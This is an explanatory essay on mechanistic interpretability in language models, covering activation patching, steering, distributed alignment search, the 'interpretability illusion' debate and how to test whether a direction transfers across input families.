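# What experiments on activation directions can and cannot show about shared mechanisms in language models

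## Directions, interventions and what it means to share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. In language models, much of this work concerns activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. In a common kind of experiment, researchers find a direction in the space of activations and show that changing the value along it flips the model's answer, say from "yes" to "no". They then find that changing the value along the same direction also flips answers to questions of another kind. This result could mean that the model handles both kinds of question by one internal process, or that two separate processes happen to respond to the same change. Researchers need further analyses to tell which.

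### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token's position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and every layer then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

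Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head decides how much weight to give to each position up to the current one, gathers information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector it finds there. A standard layer has several heads side by side, followed by one MLP block. In the formulation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ comes to

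$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the summed output of the heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP block. (Components also normalise the vector before they use it. The formula leaves this out, since for any one input it amounts roughly to a rescaling.) After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. That step is linear, so each score is itself a sum of contributions from the individual heads and MLP blocks.

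A direction is a vector $v$ of length one in this space. The projection of an activation $h$ onto it is the dot product $v \cdot h$, a single number that measures how far the activation extends along $v$. Researchers look for directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. A model's concepts may not correspond to single directions, however. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the correspondence as an approximation that holds in some settings.

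Because the stream is a sum, the projection is a sum too:

$$v \cdot h_\ell = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (v \cdot a_k + v \cdot m_k)$$

A *writer* is a component whose output raises or lowers the value along a direction, and a *reader* is a later component whose behaviour depends on that value. The vocabulary comes from Elhage and colleagues, who describe every layer as reading from the residual stream by a linear projection and writing to it by addition. A single attention head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily not interact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) therefore draws a connection between two components only where the part of the stream that one writes to overlaps with the part that the other reads from far more than chance would predict. A researcher may be able to read a value clearly from the stream even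 though it has no reader in the model.

Each prompt in these experiments belongs to an input family, a set of prompts that contain the same kind of question in the same form. "Is 3 May earlier than 9 June?", with the dates varied, is one family. "Is Anna taller than Ben?" belongs to a second. "Clara wonders whether 3 May is earlier than 9 June" belongs to a third, because it still compares dates but puts the question inside a longer sentence.

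### Three ways to intervene

To find out what an activation does, researchers change it partway through a run and let the rest of the computation continue. Three kinds of change are common in the literature.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts with different answers, save an internal state from one run, and insert it at the corresponding place in the other. They can replace the whole vector or only its projection onto a chosen direction. An advantage of this method is that the model produced the inserted value on some prompt.

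Adding a vector, often called steering, needs no second prompt at run time. The researcher chooses what multiple of the direction to add to the activation, then observes the model's answer. A large multiple can move the activation to values that no ordinary prompt would produce.

Removing a projection means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the direction, so that the value there becomes zero (or, in some versions, the average over many prompts). Researchers use this to test what the model can no longer do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that these methods fit a single framework, in which each method changes a variable in a causal model of the network and leaves the remaining relationships unchanged.

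### Five claims that are easy to run together

Papers on activation directions make, or suggest, some of the following claims:

1. A researcher can read information from the direction.
2. Changing the value along the direction changes the answer.
3. The model uses the direction on ordinary inputs.
4. The same direction works on several input families.
5. The families share a mechanism.

A home heating system shows how different these are. A temperature sensor in the hall sets the voltage on a wire that runs to the boiler cupboard, and the voltage rises as the hall gets warmer. An electrician who has never seen the wiring wants to know what controls the radiators.

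A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the refusal of requests as its example. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. It does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found, because the probe would be just as accurate if the model did not use it.

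Next the electrician puts a high voltage on the wire, and the boiler cuts out. The wire is evidently connected to something that affects the boiler, so it can be used to turn the radiators off. Similarly, a direction is a *causal handle* if manipulating it changes the model's answer in the intended way, whether or not the model itself uses that direction.

But suppose the radiators run on a timer, and the wire leads only to a safety device that stops the boiler when the hall reaches 40 degrees, which it never does. The voltmeter reading is still informative and a high voltage still stops the boiler, but the wire plays no part in the heating on a normal day. Steering experiments can mislead in the same way. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector may mix several concepts or work through shortcuts that differ from the model's natural computation. They argue that steering shows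 a vector can be used to control the model, but that it takes more evidence to show that the model represents the concept.

Now suppose the wire does control the radiators in daily use, and the house also has underfloor heating upstairs. The electrician raises the voltage by a realistic amount, and the floor heating turns off as well. In a model this would be *transfer*, where a direction that researchers found on one input family has an effect on another.

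At least three different houses would give that result, so the electrician's test cannot distinguish them. In the first, a single controller compares the voltage with the set temperature and switches both systems. The second has two controllers from different makers, both attached to the wire, each with its own rule about when to switch. In the third, the floor heating follows its own sensor upstairs, and the hall wire reaches it only through a backup switch that normally stays idle because upstairs warms up before the hall does. If a mechanism is the chain of components and operations that leads from an input to an answer, only the first house has one mechanism for both systems.

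Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the reported method supports. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues attribute it more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings. In the case of refusal, for example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

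### What families can share

The claim that two families share a mechanism is ambiguous, because a mechanism has several parts and the families may share only some of them.

The least they can share is a direction, meaning that a change along one vector affects the answers in both. In the house example, the direction is the wire, and finding it does not yet show what is connected at either end.

Two families of comparisons that share a direction may also share its readers, the components that use the value on it. For example, a model might compare dates with one set of components and heights with another, and both sets might put their result on a single "yes or no" axis. If the same late heads turn the value on that axis into an answer, those heads are a shared part of the mechanism, even though the comparison itself happens separately in each family. Conversely, two families may share writers,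 so that the same heads work out the comparison but different components use the result.

Finding the same heads in both families is therefore informative, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for example, reports this for GPT-2. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because one head can do different things in different settings. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that list the arrows between three points A, B and C. They kept these facts the same and changed only the instruction, which was to determine either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether an arrow leads directly from A to C. They slightly changed the output of an early head and measured the effect on later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct question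 more than doubled the early head's influence on one later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238), while its influence on another went from −0.0145 to almost zero. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they kept the written instruction the same and edited an early activation, and the same heads began to respond to different facts.

So one should ask what the shared heads output, as well as which heads are shared. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines both for single tasks posed in two prompting styles. On average, 73% of the heads that carry a representation of the task were common to both styles, and these heads also produced the same outputs, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found less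 overlap between the 20 most important heads for tasks given by examples and the 20 most important for the same tasks given by instructions. The two lists had seven heads in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The studies select heads by different criteria, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show how much an overlap figure depends on the selection.

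Finally, two families can share an algorithm that different components carry out. Two thermostats from different manufacturers may have no part in common and still both follow the rule "switch on below 19 degrees". Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found something close to this in three models that accept both images and text. They gave the models five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture, and identified the components responsible for each version. The text and image versions shared only 18% of their components on average. Yet performance held up when they replaced the components that process the question in one version, or those that generate the answer, with their counterparts from the other. Swapping the components that process the list or picture itself did no better than substituting random ones.

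The same pattern can appear during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia family of models over 300 billion tokens of training, using tasks such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The heads that performed a given role changed over time, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who counted the heads that different checkpoints had in common would have missed this continuity.

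Mechanisms can also be partly shared, even when they look separate. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common core that worked across relations. The type of relation modified how that core acted.

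### What depends on the difference

Someone can use a direction without knowing why it works to change a model's answers on prompts like those already tested. Not knowing why becomes a problem when the inputs are unlike those tested.

If two families share a mechanism, researchers can use what they learn about it in one family, such as where it fails or which components it needs, to make predictions about the other. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, offer evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict a model's behavior. On five tasks, they tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly after the inputs changed, for example from prices in dollars to prices in lira. Their best method checks whether the model still computes the key intermediate variables of a known mechanism. It improved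 the average AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, by 13.84% over methods that use the model's confidence or activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The changed inputs were variants of the same task, so the result only indirectly supports predictions from one family to another.

For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett measured how one head responds to changes in an earlier head, once in the model's original state and once after the edit that switches the task. They then used these measurements to predict the response to a separate intervention. Using the measurement from the matching state, instead of an average of the two, cut the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The error added by ignoring the task therefore varies a good deal between models.

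The same problem is more pressing when a developer removes a direction to suppress an unwanted behaviour and needs to know which other behaviours will change. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) tested whether an edit to one behaviour disturbs others that occupy the same directions. It represented each of several categories, such as deceptive, harmful and policy-violating requests, by a small set of directions. Pairs with high overlap sometimes had little effect on each other, and some pairs with low overlap had strong effects. The effects were also asymmetric. Intervening on one behaviour could change a second considerably, while the reverse intervention did almost nothing. Overlap, as usually measured, is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. The explanation has to come from the order of the computation, meaning which components write the values in question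 and which read them afterwards.

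## Testing whether a direction is used within one family

Researchers need to know that the model uses a direction in one family before they ask whether two families share it. To test this, they choose pairs of prompts, obtain a direction, intervene along it, and compare the result with controls. A direction can pass much of this test by reliably changing the model's answers, even if the model does not normally use it to produce them.

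### Choosing the pairs

Each pair has a base prompt, in which the researchers intervene, and a source prompt, which supplies the new value. The two should have different correct answers and otherwise differ as little as possible. For date comparisons, "Is 3 May earlier than 9 June?" could be paired with "Is 9 June earlier than 3 May?", which has the same words and the opposite answer. It helps if both prompts have the same number of tokens, because each position in one then has a counterpart in the other.

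A direction can also capture differences between the prompts other than the intended one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, checked this for six tasks from CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models. The tasks concern grammatical number, but their pairs also change the noun ("senators" against "minister"). When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, the effects of learned directions stayed about the same size, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. The noun change therefore had little influence on the results for these tasks, but a separate experiment was needed to show this.

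Researchers also keep some pairs back for testing, preferably pairs that use new vocabulary and sentence templates. Otherwise they may find a direction that works only for particular names or dates.

### Obtaining a direction

The simplest method for finding a direction, the difference of means, averages the activations at a chosen layer and position over all prompts with the answer "yes", subtracts the average over all prompts with the answer "no", and scales the result to length one. The weights of a linear probe that separates the two groups also form a direction. Neither method uses information about how an intervention changes the model's answer.

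Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, does take it into account. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, set out the procedure. The researchers first write down a simple causal model of the task, for instance "work out which date is earlier, store the result, output it". From this they derive the answer that the language model ought to give if only the stored result changed. They freeze the language model's weights, start from a random direction, and patch along it in many pairs. Gradient descent then rotates the direction so as to reduce the loss

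$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the base prompt, $\hat{h}_k$ the patched state and $c_k$ the intended answer. (The full method learns a new set of axes for the whole space and can assign several dimensions to each of several variables. A single direction is the smallest case.) The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs on held-out pairs that give the intended answer. The same test on pairs from another family measures transfer.

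### Intervening

Write $h_b$ for the state in the base run, $h_s$ for the state at the same place in the source run, and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference. With $d$ a direction of length one, patching along it replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + d\,(d \cdot \Delta)$$

This sets the projection onto $d$ to its value in the source run and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ as it was. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$, and removing a projection, give respectively

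$$h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h - d\,(d \cdot h)$$

Patching and adding test for sufficiency, or whether changing the state only along the direction is enough to change the answer. Removing the projection tests for necessity, or whether the model needs the value along that direction to answer. The hall wire that leads only to a safety device would pass a sufficiency test but fail a necessity test, because the heating would run as before if the electrician cut the wire.

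Removing a direction can also mislead. The model may still answer correctly without a direction it normally uses, because the same information is present elsewhere or because later components compensate. Performance may also drop merely because zero is far from any value the projection normally takes, so some researchers set the projection to its average instead. Another test of necessity is to patch in everything except the direction, which makes the state $h_s - d\,(d \cdot \Delta)$. If the model then still gives the base prompt's answer, the effect of this site on the answer depended on $d$.

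### Controls

Patching along a random direction shows how much the answer moves when the direction carries no relevant information. Training DAS on arbitrary labels shows how much of its success comes from the training procedure. DAS does poorly on a stricter control, an untrained network. The CausalGym benchmark found that DAS produced effects even in a model with random weights.

The most useful control is whole-state patching, in which $h_s$ replaces $h_b$ completely. It requires no training or choice of direction, so any effect comes from what the network computed at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned direction with it. They measure the answer in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the source answer's probability to the base answer's. $T$ is the change in log odds when the whole prompt changes from base to source, and $G$ is the change when only the state at one site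 does.

If every path from the prompt to the answer runs through the site, $G$ equals $T$. This holds for the last state before the output, since only a fixed final step comes after it. At most other sites $G$ is smaller, because the answer also depends on positions that the patch doesn't change.

### An effect through a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how a direction can pass the patching test by combining two unrelated components. The network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is $0$ times the first plus $2$ times the second plus $1$ times the third, which equals $x$.

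The first unit holds the input, but the output ignores it, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input, although a nonzero value would change the output. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, then $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$.

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden values | Output |
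|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does not change the output, but patching along the sum of their directions changes it as much as patching unit 3 does. The two inputs differ in unit 1, so their projections onto the combined direction also differ. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding $(2, 2, 0)$ to the activations. Unit 1 does not affect the output, but adding 2 to unit 2 raises the output by 4, even though unit 2 is zero on every ordinary input.

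Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like those described above, in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction for name order among the block's internal activations. They also used it to find one in the residual stream just after layer 8.

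There are several ways to check whether the model uses a direction. The block's 3,072 activations reach the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. One can split any direction into a part that this matrix removes and a part that it transmits, then patch along the transmitted part alone. If the original patch relied on the removed part, most of the effect should vanish. One can also compare how well each part separates the two kinds of prompt, and patch the whole block.

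The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's lead, measured in log odds. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong one is more likely.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its transmitted part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block the effect mostly disappears without the ignored part, and patching the whole block even helps the correct name slightly. The ignored part also separated the two word orders much better than the transmitted part did. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is invisible to all later components, so there the "transmitted part" is what the three main heads that use the signal can read.)

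In a further experiment, which seems to me the most telling, Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, trained DAS again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect evidently depends on where the block sits, after the heads that supply the signal and before those that use it. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP blocks in that position.

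### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the check, some of the evidence and the word "illusion".

They apply the check to unit 3 of the tiny network, which both sides regard as faithful. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which does not affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching along the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the original effect, so the check would wrongly count unit 3 as illusory.

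That figure depends on the length of the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of one. After rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. But the transmitted part of the combined direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies along the same line, so it also gives 5 once rescaled. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check is no use in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. The check fails because the network's output is a single number, so every direction that has any effect has the same transmitted part once rescaled. GPT-2's matrix has 768 outputs, so the check has much more scope to distinguish directions there.

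Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence vary in strength. The MLP direction flipped the answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of them, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They add that log odds can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves its lead without changing the answer. In this task, however, the lead was large to begin with, averaging about 3.3 in log odds, so a 46.7% reduction takes the odds from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads supply the signal, so one should not expect patching a single component to flip many answers.

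Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the source prompt's answer. The name-order experiment avoids this weakness because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

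Researchers still disagree about whether to call such effects "illusions". Wu and colleagues think the effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the tiny network the labels depend on the choice of axes. If the axes are rotated so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes one of them, that direction carries the signal and the other two become the disconnected and dormant ones. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either choice of axes.

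For GPT-2, they argue from the boundaries between components, because a similar rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They also find it unlikely that the MLP block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, since the same would have to be true of every block in such a position. The result with random weights supports them, because if a block that has learned nothing also contains such a direction, finding one is no evidence of what the model learned.

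### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, the DAS direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole state that contains it (123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this is possible.

Suppose the answer responds roughly linearly to small changes in the state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the response to a change in each coordinate. Patching the whole state then changes the answer by $w \cdot \Delta$, and patching along $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Now take a full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$ at right angles to one another. The pieces $d_i\,(d_i \cdot \Delta)$ add up to $\Delta$, so

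$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

To first order, the effects of the parts sum to the effect of the whole. Some of these effects can be negative, and one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the combined effect of the other parts is negative.

Their smallest example has two dimensions, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the prompts differ. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has a larger effect, 1.207, because it also shifts the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which affects the answer but does not differ between the prompts. The perpendicular direction cancels this shift and contributes −0.207.

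If instead $w = (0, 1)$, the whole state has no effect and the halfway direction has an effect of one half, so the direction again works through a dormant path. But comparing these effect sizes does not always reveal a dormant path. In the network of Makelov and colleagues, for example, the combined direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

When all pairs share one response direction, the largest effect that a single direction can have, relative to the whole, is

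$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the mean change in the state and the response direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last state before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. The formula then gives about 3.3. Hence there is usually a lot of room above the whole-state effect, and a method that searches for large effects will tend to use it.

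DAS is such a method. The loss above keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, even after its probability exceeds what the source prompt would produce. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a short movie review and completes "This movie is" with "great" or "terrible". At the last state before the output, where patching the whole state gives exactly $T$, DAS reached 2.98 times $T$.

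To find out where the excess came from, they replaced the usual loss with a squared error, which is smallest when the patch changes the answer by exactly $T$, and kept everything else the same. They trained with both losses from the same starting directions, on 90 tasks in fourteen models. Directions trained with the usual loss changed the answer by more than $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could do so. With the squared error, the change differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. The excess does not show up as overfitting on held-out pairs, because the extra shift is common to all pairs and carries over to new ones.

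The choice of target matters just as much inside the network. Across six small models, DAS with the usual loss had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. DAS trained with a squared error toward $T$ also overshot. When the target was instead $G$, the effect of whole-state patching at that place, the trained effect was close to $G$.

The difference of means, which involves no such training, and the gradient also stayed close to $G$. But the direction halfway between them, which also involves no training, had 2.11 times the summed effect of whole-state patching. The excess therefore depends on which direction one patches, and training for a large effect is one way to find a direction that produces it.

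This excess affects published comparisons. On CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead to the excess, so the ranking is poor evidence that DAS locates variables more precisely than other methods.

They propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. The effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Away from the final state, they patch the place both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect, so as not to underrate it.
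2. The ratio of the learned effect to this reference. Where the ratio is clearly above one, the surplus is not additional evidence about the model.
3. Whether the reference is above zero at all. If it is not, a learned effect does not show that the model uses that place.

They also recommend freezing attention patterns to see how much of the effect depends on them. Four places in the movie-review example show how the results can differ (effects as multiples of $T$):

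| Place | Whole state | DAS | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | Within what the model itself produces |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | Mostly surplus |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | No evidence of use |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | About two thirds surplus |

The comparison measures the size of an effect, so it cannot settle whether the direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than the whole state, yet it passed all the other tests that Makelov and colleagues gave it. The reference can also be too low, because it covers only the last token of a phrase and at most one other part of the sentence, and so misses anything the model spreads more widely.

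### States the model never produces

A patch inserts a value that the model computed for one prompt into a state that it computed for another, and the combination may never occur naturally. Suppose the states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc.

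Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods: patching with a difference of means, DAS, and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of directions). In each case, the modified states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Patching in an activation that no prompt produces is often harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a vector $u$ to zero, then $W(h + u) = Wh$, and adding $u$ changes nothing downstream. Later layers may also use only the sign of some value. A patch can then give that value an unusual size, in a combination that no prompt produces, without changing the output, as long as the sign stays the same. Whether such a patch matters depends on the claim, because a change that leaves a block's output intact could still invalidate a claim about a step inside the block.

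Their harmful case is a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. The natural A states are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the natural B states are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The network has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and it classifies a state as A if the sum of their outputs is positive. The first two units detect the A states. The third unit's input is the sum of the first two coordinates minus the sum of the last two, so it outputs zero for all four natural states.

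The difference of means from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network answers A with a score of 0.5. But the first two units are inactive, and the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. One of the natural A states also scores exactly 0.5, so we can't detect this problem from the output alone. If we add the same vector to the second B state, the score comes from the first unit, as it would for a natural A state.

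Such a change can also affect behavior only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a value representing context to this network, it still classified the modified state as A in some contexts. In others, it classified the state as a third class, C, at context values too low to produce C naturally. An intervention that looks safe on the prompts tested may therefore behave differently in other contexts, and nobody can test them all.

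They suggest reporting how far patched states depart from natural ones and testing in varied contexts. They also tried adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced the departure without lowering accuracy. They caution that the term reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. Distance alone is not a reliable guide to whether a patch activates a hidden pathway. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, a patch along a direction never moves the state further than a whole-state patch would, but it can still activate a pathway that the whole-state patch leaves inactive.

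### Different vectors, the same behaviour

Even a direction with a real and proportionate effect need not be the only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one cannot recover a unique steering vector from its effects on behaviour. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the scores for possible next tokens respond to small changes in the state. If $J u = 0$ for some vector $u$, then

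$$J(v + u) = Jv$$

and adding $u$ to a steering vector $v$ makes no difference to the output. Any multiple of $u$ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The proof holds only for small, roughly linear changes, and only if such a $u$ exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that one exists because activations vary mainly along 57 to 139 of their thousands of dimensions. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the remaining dimensions have no effect through $J$. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no part of the residual stream after layer 8 that is invisible to all later components. Exact equivalence may therefore be rarer than the argument suggests.

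The experiments test a looser claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered versions of Llama and Qwen for traits such as formality and politeness, first with the original vector and then with random vectors at right angles added to it. Automatic classifiers rated the trait in each text. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between text steered with and without the added vectors was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by convention.

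Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar ratings, even when they pointed in quite different directions. The results were less clear in one comparison across types of prompt, where the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. The researchers attributed these differences to noisy classifiers.

The outputs themselves differed substantially. When the added vector was as long as the original, the difference between the two steered runs' next-token scores was 54% to 105% as large as the change steering had caused. The experiments support the claim that many vectors are interchangeable as measured by a trait classifier. This still undermines the common inference from "this vector makes the text more formal" to "this vector is how the model represents formality".

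### The claim that a direction can support

Suppose a direction for date comparisons passes everything. Patching along it changes the answer on held-out pairs, and removing it impairs the answer. Its effect is no larger than that of the whole state at the same place, and it survives without the parts that later components ignore. The patched states resemble natural ones, and random directions and untrained networks show nothing similar. The researchers may then claim the following:

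> In this model, on date comparisons of this form, the state at this layer and position carries information about which date is earlier. The model's answer depends on that information, and the value along this direction captures a measured share of it.

The share is the direction's effect divided by the effect of the whole state. The claim refers to "this direction" rather than "the model's direction for earlier dates" because other directions might capture as much. The claim does not identify which components compute the value or which ones use it, and it applies only to the family tested.

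## Testing whether the direction works across families

Suppose a direction for date comparisons has passed these tests. Researchers can then test whether it also works on height comparisons by patching along it, without changing it, between paired height prompts such as "Is Anna taller than Ben?" and "Is Ben taller than Anna?". The direction transfers if patching flips the answers.

### The transfer matrix

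With several families, researchers can fit a direction on each and test it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training family and a column for each test family. The diagonal contains the effects within each family, and the other entries contain the effects of directions fitted on one family and tested on another.

Raw effects are hard to compare because some families respond more strongly than others, even to their own direction. Researchers therefore divide each entry by a diagonal entry. Dividing by the training family's entry gives the share of its effect that a direction keeps in a new family. Dividing by the test family's entry compares the direction's effect with that of a direction fitted to the test family. Diagonal entries for directions found with DAS may exceed the effect of patching the whole state, so it's worth reporting that effect for the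 test family too.

The matrix need not be symmetric. For small changes, the effect in family B of a direction $d_A$ fitted on family A is roughly

$$E_{A \to B} = (w_B \cdot d_A)(d_A \cdot \Delta_B)$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the average difference between the two states in a pair from B, and $w_B$ is the gradient of the answer there. Transfer fails if either factor is zero, but for different reasons. If the first is zero, the answer in B does not depend on the value along $d_A$. If the second is zero, the prompts in B do not differ along $d_A$, so the patch changes nothing. Researchers can measure the second factor directly from the activations.

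Here is an example of one-way transfer in two dimensions. In both families the answer depends only on the first coordinate, so $w_A = w_B = (1, 0)$. The pairs in A differ only in that coordinate, with $\Delta_A = (1, 0)$. The pairs in B also differ in something that has no bearing on the answer, with $\Delta_B = (1, 2)$. The difference of means then gives $d_A = (1, 0)$ and $d_B = (1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$, and these effects:

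| Direction fitted on | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |

In family B, the direction $d_B$ has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so testing it only there would reveal no problem. In family A, it has only a fifth of that effect. The model uses the same coordinate in both families, so the difference comes entirely from how the method fits the direction.

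Leave-one-family-out training, in which researchers fit one direction on all families but one and test it on the family left out, can reduce this problem. Suppose a third family C has $\Delta_C = (1, -2)$. A direction fitted on C alone also keeps only a fifth of its effect in A. But the average difference over B and C is $(1, 0)$, which has its full effect in A because the irrelevant parts cancel. Pooling doesn't show which training family was responsible for a success, so the matrix is still needed.

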